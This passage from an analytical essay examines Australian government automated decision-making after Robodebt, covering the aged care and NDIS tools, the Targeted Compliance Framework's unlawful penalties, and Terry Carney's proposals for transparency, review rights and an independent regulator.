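In November 2025 the health department made the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory in aged care. A human assessor collects information about an older person, and the tool converts it into a funding classification. iTnews reported that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, and that assessors could not override it. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and by April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints. The Senate had passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again, but the lower house had not. The government later allowed some corrections, but only in aged care and only where a result was "clearly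 incorrect", according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. A 2026 bill to change the scheme allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defined these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that the scheme's chief executive could use these provisions to automate a broad range of administrative action.

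UTS (2026) published two main criticisms of the bill in June. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automated decisions but did not specify what the guidance had to contain. It also removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer when a computer had made the decision. Ed Santow, the institute's co-director and a former Human Rights Commissioner, thought people would find automated decisions harder to challenge than human ones.

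The government agreed to several amendments in July. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes their aims as stronger safeguards and clearer law. Parliament passed the amended bill in August.

The planned NDIS assessment tool could also weaken the Administrative Review Tribunal. In her March 2026 paper, Chaney wrote that the tribunal could only order a new assessment and have the results entered into the tool again, and that no human could change the tool's output. On this description, the tribunal could not substitute its own decision on a support package.

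### Kate Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. She presented it as a way to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, and argued that without it the government was waiting for each system to fail before fixing it. In her second reading speech, which The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quoted, she accepted that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people.

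The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, without creating a new power to automate. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) gives its main provisions:

- Agencies could not automate unlawfully, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements, though with exceptions.
- They would have to assess the risks before automating a significant action.
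- People affected by an automated decision would receive notice and a meaningful explanation.
- Humans would be able to override high-risk systems, and people would keep their existing rights of review.
- A public register would list the government's systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would review and audit them.

The general ban on automating discretion is almost the opposite of the NDIS bill's approach. The Ombudsman's role would meet recommendation 17.2 by expanding an existing body, one of the two options the Commission gave.

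Carney's account of Robodebt gives some reason to doubt that choice. A 2025 Act requires agency heads and staff to assist the Ombudsman and gives the office wider access to agency records. Carney welcomes these changes but points out that the Ombudsman already had powerful tools during Robodebt and did not use them. Regular audits could help because the office would no longer have to decide whether a complaint justified confronting a department.

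Chaney also cites a survey of her electorate. More than 80 per cent of the 761 respondents were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules in legislation. People who answer a local member's survey may not represent Australians generally, but groups for older people and people with disability have also called for safeguards.

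The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own framework. OPAX lists the bill as still before Parliament and records no votes on it.

### A compliance system that did not follow the law

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) shows what can happen when nobody checks whether an automated system still matches its legislation. Job seekers report their activities through a phone app, which shows a green, orange or red zone as they collect demerit points. Most have no human case manager. Someone who misses a requirement normally has their payment suspended, then receives back pay after complying. Repeated or serious failures can halve the payment, then stop it.

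In 2022 a change in the law made cancellation discretionary, so an official had to consider all of a person's circumstances before deciding whether to cancel their payment. But nobody programmed this change into the system, which continued to treat cancellation as mandatory. The Ombudsman reported the failure in August 2025. Carney recounts in his lecture that the Ombudsman also found the government had gone three years without introducing digital protections that the law required.

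The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system separately and could not give assurance that any aspect of it complied with the law. It found that the legal basis for penalties could not be "consistently documented, verified, or reconciled" with the legislation. Deloitte's figures for one quarter show how many people the system reaches:

| Measure | People | Share of those covered |
|---|---|---|
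| Subject to activity requirements | 641,135 | 100% |
| Received demerits | 192,915 | 30.1% |
| Had a payment suspended | 194,670 | 30.4% |

These figures do not show how many penalties were unlawful. Many of the suspensions may have been valid, and permanent loss of payment was rare, at about 50 decisions a quarter. But the Ombudsman considered that even a short suspension could be "catastrophic" for someone living below the poverty line, because back pay arrives too late to cover that week's food or rent.

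The system also miscounted the 28 days that people had to reconnect with their employment services provider. It started counting on the day they lost contact, but the law required it to start when they were first notified. By one estimate, this put about 310,000 people at risk of having their payments cancelled.

The causes Carney lists were familiar from Robodebt: poor coordination between policy staff and a weak legal branch, too little consultation, missing external advice and inadequate quality checks.

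In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department raised the option of a duty to update automated systems when the law changes, which addresses this kind of failure. But the employment department was already bound by the 2022 change and did not follow it. A second duty to obey the law would probably achieve little unless someone outside the department checked the software, as the Commission proposed in recommendation 17.2.

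The employment department began pausing some of its most severe penalties in 2024. In October 2026 it confirmed that they would resume from the 26th. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the system's unfair and unlawful decisions.

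## The statute Carney argues for, 2025 to 2026

In his 2026 article, Carney tests the post-Robodebt reforms against two imaginary schemes. One is identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful. The other uses machine learning or a large language model and promises ministers similar savings. He chose these cases because Robodebt ended only when a court found an error of law. He doubts that the checks that existed at the time would have ended either scheme without a change of government.

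Parliament could plausibly make a scheme like Robodebt lawful by amending the Social Security Act to authorise income averaging, much as it validated income apportionment in 2025. The tribunal could then correct a wrong income figure, but it could not refuse to apply the formula. In his lecture, Carney describes a similar change to the disability pension in the 1990s, when the government replaced case-by-case judgements of a person's capacity for work with points scored under a set of tables. Claimants could still go to the tribunal, but it could do little more than redo the scoring.

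### Four questions about the next scheme

Carney asks whether people would find out that a computer was involved, whether they could seek review, whether one person's success would lead to correction for everyone, and whether the government would act.

By March 2018 any interested Australian could know that Robodebt was a crude automated system for raising debts, but its details remained obscure even to the legal aid solicitors and the experienced barrister, Peter Hanks KC, in the two Federal Court challenges. A future government could keep a scheme's design in exempt cabinet documents. People could still use a freedom of information request to confirm that an agency had automated a decision, but only if they already suspected it.

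The prospects for review are poor if, as with Robodebt, only about one debt in 2,000 reaches the tribunal. Even if the tribunal refers a systemic error, the agency only has to report what it has done, which doesn't guarantee that it will fix the error for everyone else.

Officials suspended recovery of apportionment debts fairly promptly after the 2024 tribunal ruling. The employment department was slower with the Targeted Compliance Framework, and the Ombudsman criticised the department for taking ten months to pause cancellations after it recognised the problem. In both cases officials were responding to a breach of the law, so neither shows what they would do about a lawful scheme that produced bad results.

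### Open algorithms

Carney wants full transparency for every algorithm the government uses in welfare. Agencies would have to disclose their automation on public websites and give the code to people who asked for it.

His main example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI), a decades-old statistical tool that sorts unemployed people into streams of employment services, from cheap online self-service to well-funded help for people with complex needs. Each stream comes with obligations that a person must meet to keep their payment. The government developed the formula in-house and keeps it secret. Unlike most countries with similar tools, Australia publishes no data on how often the JSCI misclassifies people, and no human routinely checks or overrides the result. A person in the wrong stream therefore has little chance of showing that the tool made a mistake. In May 2026 the government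 announced that it would replace the JSCI, but Carney thinks it has given too little detail to justify much optimism.

He would apply the same rule to software that the government buys and to contractors that deliver welfare services, because otherwise vulnerable people would lose their right to an explanation through a commercial contract they had no part in. If no company will sell on those terms, he argues, the government should build its own system, even at a higher cost. It would have a reasonable time to negotiate disclosure for systems it already uses or find replacements.

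The Attorney-General's Department asked in its consultation how to balance transparency against the protection of sensitive systems. Carney thinks this is the wrong question to ask about welfare. His case is strong for programs that calculate payments, because the legislation already sets out the formula and code that follows it would reveal little more to a fraudster. The department's concern about fraud is stronger for tools that select claims for investigation, since someone who knew the thresholds could stay below them. Freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold documents whose release would undermine their methods for tests or audits, subject to a public interest test, but Carney's rule has no equivalent exception.

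His rule also goes further than the recommendation he is defending. In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission wanted algorithms made available "to enable independent expert scrutiny", which an agency could arguably do by giving outside experts confidential access. This would protect fraud controls, but a person disputing a debt would have to rely on what the experts chose to examine.

Open code would also be less useful for Carney's imaginary machine-learning scheme. Anyone reading Robodebt's rules could have seen that they spread a total evenly across fortnights. The Attorney-General's Department points out that even the programmers of a machine-learning system may be unable to explain a particular result. Outsiders would need to test such a system's results and error rates as well as read its code.

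### Notice and reasons

Carney wants agencies to tell people about automation as soon as they could use the information, and again when advising them of their right to go to the tribunal. European Union data protection law already requires a form of notice. For Carney, a notice is adequate only if it helps the recipient decide whether to challenge the decision. The recipient may have limited English, poor literacy or little experience with government. A sentence at the bottom of a letter saying that a computer made the decision would not be enough.

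The Attorney-General's Department accepts the general principle of notice but warns of "notification fatigue". Agencies could send so many notices about minor or routine decisions that people might stop reading them. One answer would be to reserve detailed notices for decisions that hurt someone, such as a debt or a suspended payment.

Australian common law gives people no general right to reasons for a government decision, but legislation often grants one. Someone entitled to have a decision reviewed by the tribunal, or by a court under the main judicial review statute, can generally ask for reasons. The department therefore thought a new duty to explain automated decisions could duplicate existing law in many cases.

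However, these rights, and the agency's duty to tell people that they can seek external review, apply only once the agency has made a decision. During Robodebt, according to Carney, the welfare department deliberately avoided making the final decision that the law required before a review, and delayed it when people pressed for one, so they had to keep arguing with officials or give up. The existing duty to give reasons was therefore little help at the stage when an explanation might have stopped the debt.

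### What counts as a decision

Under the usual test, which the High Court set in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), a reviewable decision must generally be "final or operative and determinative". An intermediate conclusion counts as one only if the legislation provides for it separately and it resolves a substantive issue.

This test suits a single official deciding a case. It works less well when a computer puts someone in a category, the category determines their obligations, and they later lose their payment for missing one. The JSCI is the first step in such a chain, and its classifications are not reviewable. Carney would make them reviewable because the choice of stream affects whether a person can meet the conditions of their payment.

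Carney would not extend individual review to tools that select cases for fraud or overpayment investigations. In his view, selection by an algorithm does no more harm than a human investigator's choice of which file to open first. He would still have a regulator check these tools for bias.

That distinction is sensible only if a real investigation follows. Centrelink's data matching was a selection tool until Robodebt removed the investigation. A statute could deal with this by excluding a selection tool from review only if a person must investigate before the agency acts against anyone.

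The Attorney-General's Department also saw a case for looking beyond final decisions. It gave the example of an official who signs off a computer's recommendation without analysing the data. But it warned that regulating every administrative action would burden agencies even where nobody's rights were affected. Carney likewise accepts that most of the steps leading to a welfare decision do not need individual review, and that it is hard to write a definition that covers only those that do.

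Victoria Adelmant and Jennifer Raso, whose work on Britain's Universal Credit Carney cites, question whether the law should keep treating a "decision" as the thing people challenge. Automated welfare can involve a long chain of agencies, databases and employers, and the official who deals with the public may be unable to explain or correct the result.

### Harm or risk

Many proposals for regulating automation impose stricter rules on riskier systems. The Attorney-General's Department suggested that human referral and review rights could apply to higher-risk uses, such as discretionary decisions. Kate Chaney's bill would also place stronger controls on high-risk systems, according to OPAX.

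Carney argues that risk tiers have no place in welfare because a small error can do great harm when a computer repeats it. His example is apportionment. A hypothetical error of $2 a fortnight would cost one person $52 a year and 100,000 people a total of $5.2 million a year, although each decision would look trivial.

He also objects that risk tiers require officials to judge how large a loss must be to matter to someone much poorer than they are. He cites the sociologist W. G. Runciman, whose 1966 research on relative deprivation suggests that an accusation of wrongdoing, or any debt at all, may hurt people with little money more deeply.

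Carney would instead start from the kinds of harm that automation causes. He draws on the legal scholar Sylvia Lu, who proposes harm-based impact assessments, individual remedies and full disclosure. Her main categories are harms to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. For welfare he prefers a list by Colin Watson and colleagues, who studied people using Universal Credit online. Their list covers the time and money people spend dealing with a system, their loss of control, the risks they take on, and harms specific to the service. Carney notes that even this list leaves out the speed and scale of automated welfare.

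The main argument for risk-based rules is that a regulator with limited staff should spend less time on drone noise certificates than on welfare debts. Risk and harm are also harder to separate than Carney suggests, because assessing a system's harms before its launch means predicting what might go wrong. Apportionment shows the danger of assessing each decision in isolation, but a risk assessment that considered how many people the system affected could have identified the same problem.

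Part of his objection is still useful. Regulators should assess whole systems, and they should not apply weaker protections to any welfare system on the grounds that its individual errors are small. A risk-based statute could meet both requirements by putting all automated welfare decisions in its highest tier.

In a footnote, Carney concedes that more nuanced rules may suit areas such as commerce and customs. His strict rules are for welfare and other services that make large numbers of decisions about ordinary people. The statute would need to define that boundary, but he does not say exactly where it should be.

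### A regulator that does not wait for complaints

Most of these protections depend on someone noticing a problem and complaining. Carney therefore wants a regulator that can look for harm on its own initiative and enforce the rules. He considered letting people challenge the design of an automated system at the Administrative Review Tribunal, but thought this could stretch the tribunal's role too far and attract vexatious applications. He would prefer to let people take such concerns directly to the regulator.

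Carney prefers the model proposed by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng. Their proposed body would review individual cases on request and high-profile cases automatically. It would also monitor systems continuously to check that they worked as intended and that agencies kept them up to date. Such monitoring could have caught the failure to update the Targeted Compliance Framework after the law changed in 2022.

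The regulator would be hard to keep independent, because the government would fund it and probably appoint its head. The Royal Commission linked the Ombudsman's inaction over Robodebt to a culture of "keeping in with government", and the Administrative Review Council had lost all its funding. Carney does not explain how a new regulator would avoid the same problems. Secure funding and a duty to publish its findings would help.

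Even a fast regulator might act only after people had been harmed, so Carney also considers ways to prevent bad schemes from starting. One is co-design, in which the people who will use a system help design it. He criticises the Attorney-General's Department for never mentioning co-design in the consultation paper, but he also concludes that it "offers little". He thinks co-design is genuine only if users can decide whether automation is needed, control the form it takes and change it after launch. Governments more often choose a scheme first and then ask people to approve it. They also keep large savings measures secret until they announce the budget, which rules out real consultation beforehand.

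Carney thinks public hearings before an independent body, similar to those for planning approvals, would probably give enough protection. But he considers them politically unrealistic because of the cost and delay, among other reasons. His fallback is to require the government to introduce a new system as a trial and change it in response to what users report. The Department of Finance would have to accept that the expected savings might shrink.

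A trial is not enough by itself, since Robodebt also began as a pilot. A trial would offer much better protection if the regulator evaluated it and could stop the scheme from expanding.

### Whether a statute would reach the causes

Several scholars Carney discusses give reasons to doubt that rules about automation would have prevented Robodebt. Paul Henman argues that Robodebt was not a technological failure and blames a public service culture too eager to please ministers. Carney largely agrees about the technology. In his lecture, he also cites the over-recovery of Centrelink debts revealed in October 2025 as evidence that human or process failures can cause large-scale harm without automation. Henman's argument is a good reason not to rely on technical standards alone, but it is a weaker objection to an outside regulator, because a regulator would be most useful when a department's own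 officials would not challenge a minister's plans.

Jacob Priergaard traces Robodebt to the budget process, the split between departments that set welfare policy and those that deliver it, and the system for enforcing welfare rules. The welfare delivery portfolio had to find savings but could not change policies that belonged to another department. Its two main options were to make its services cheaper or to pursue recipients harder, and Robodebt was expected to do both. An automation statute would leave these incentives in place, although compulsory trials would make the projected savings less certain. Priergaard thinks the Royal Commission's recommendations did not address the problem either.

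Monika Zalnieriute's criticism applies to more of Carney's programme, including his demands for open code, notice and wider review. She argues that AI scholars and regulators have embraced transparency, individual rights and fair procedures without asking whether these measures can tackle power. A person could receive a clear notice, read the code and win an appeal while the government continued to run the scheme against everyone else. Carney notes that Zalnieriute concentrates on the power of technology companies, but he accepts that procedural rights are not enough to control a government, and this is a large part of his case for a regulator.

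Ng proposes a combination of legal, political and managerial controls in *Combatting the Code* (2025), the subject of a book forum on the public law site AUSPUBLAW. Carney finds this broader approach appealing, but he doubts that departments will reliably correct themselves. He would add regular outside scrutiny, such as performance audits, to their internal checks.

Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed public interest litigators, technology policy activists and legal scholars. They argue that, because new regulation faces political obstacles, Australia will have to rely at least partly on enforcing existing laws. One interviewee called such litigation legal "retrofitting". This approach is realistic while the government has no bill of its own, and the Robodebt cases show that it can work, but it would help much less if a scheme like Robodebt were lawful. Carney adds that test cases need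 money, and that no law prevents a future government from again directing legal aid commissions not to run public interest litigation.

### The lecture and the article

In his December 2025 lecture, Carney put more hope in measures outside the law. He suggested that they "may offer a better response to systemic injustices in social services", and that neither law nor regulation could prevent such failures alone. In the article, which covers events well into 2026, he calls for a regulator with enforcement powers. He also said in the lecture that more regulation was needed, so the two positions are compatible, but their emphasis differs.

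The lecture is less specific about the other measures. Carney compares welfare scandals to pandemics, where he thinks community values matter more than the formal machinery of public health. He also considers network governance, which relies on cooperation between government and outside organisations, but admits the concept is "a trifle woolly". His most concrete example is social security fraud, where he says a shift from punishment towards prevention and nudges worked well.

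Carney cites discouraging evidence about public attitudes. He draws on Priergaard's comparison with the Netherlands, where a scandal over childcare benefits led to remorse and a determination to reform. The Dutch scandal affected families from across society, while most of Robodebt's victims were unemployed. Carney also cites research on media coverage as evidence that hostility towards unemployed people has hardly eased since the Royal Commission.

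This makes the article's proposal look stronger than the lecture's. A regulator could protect welfare recipients even if the public had little sympathy for them. But Parliament would first have to create the regulator, and ministers have little reason to hurry when the public is indifferent.
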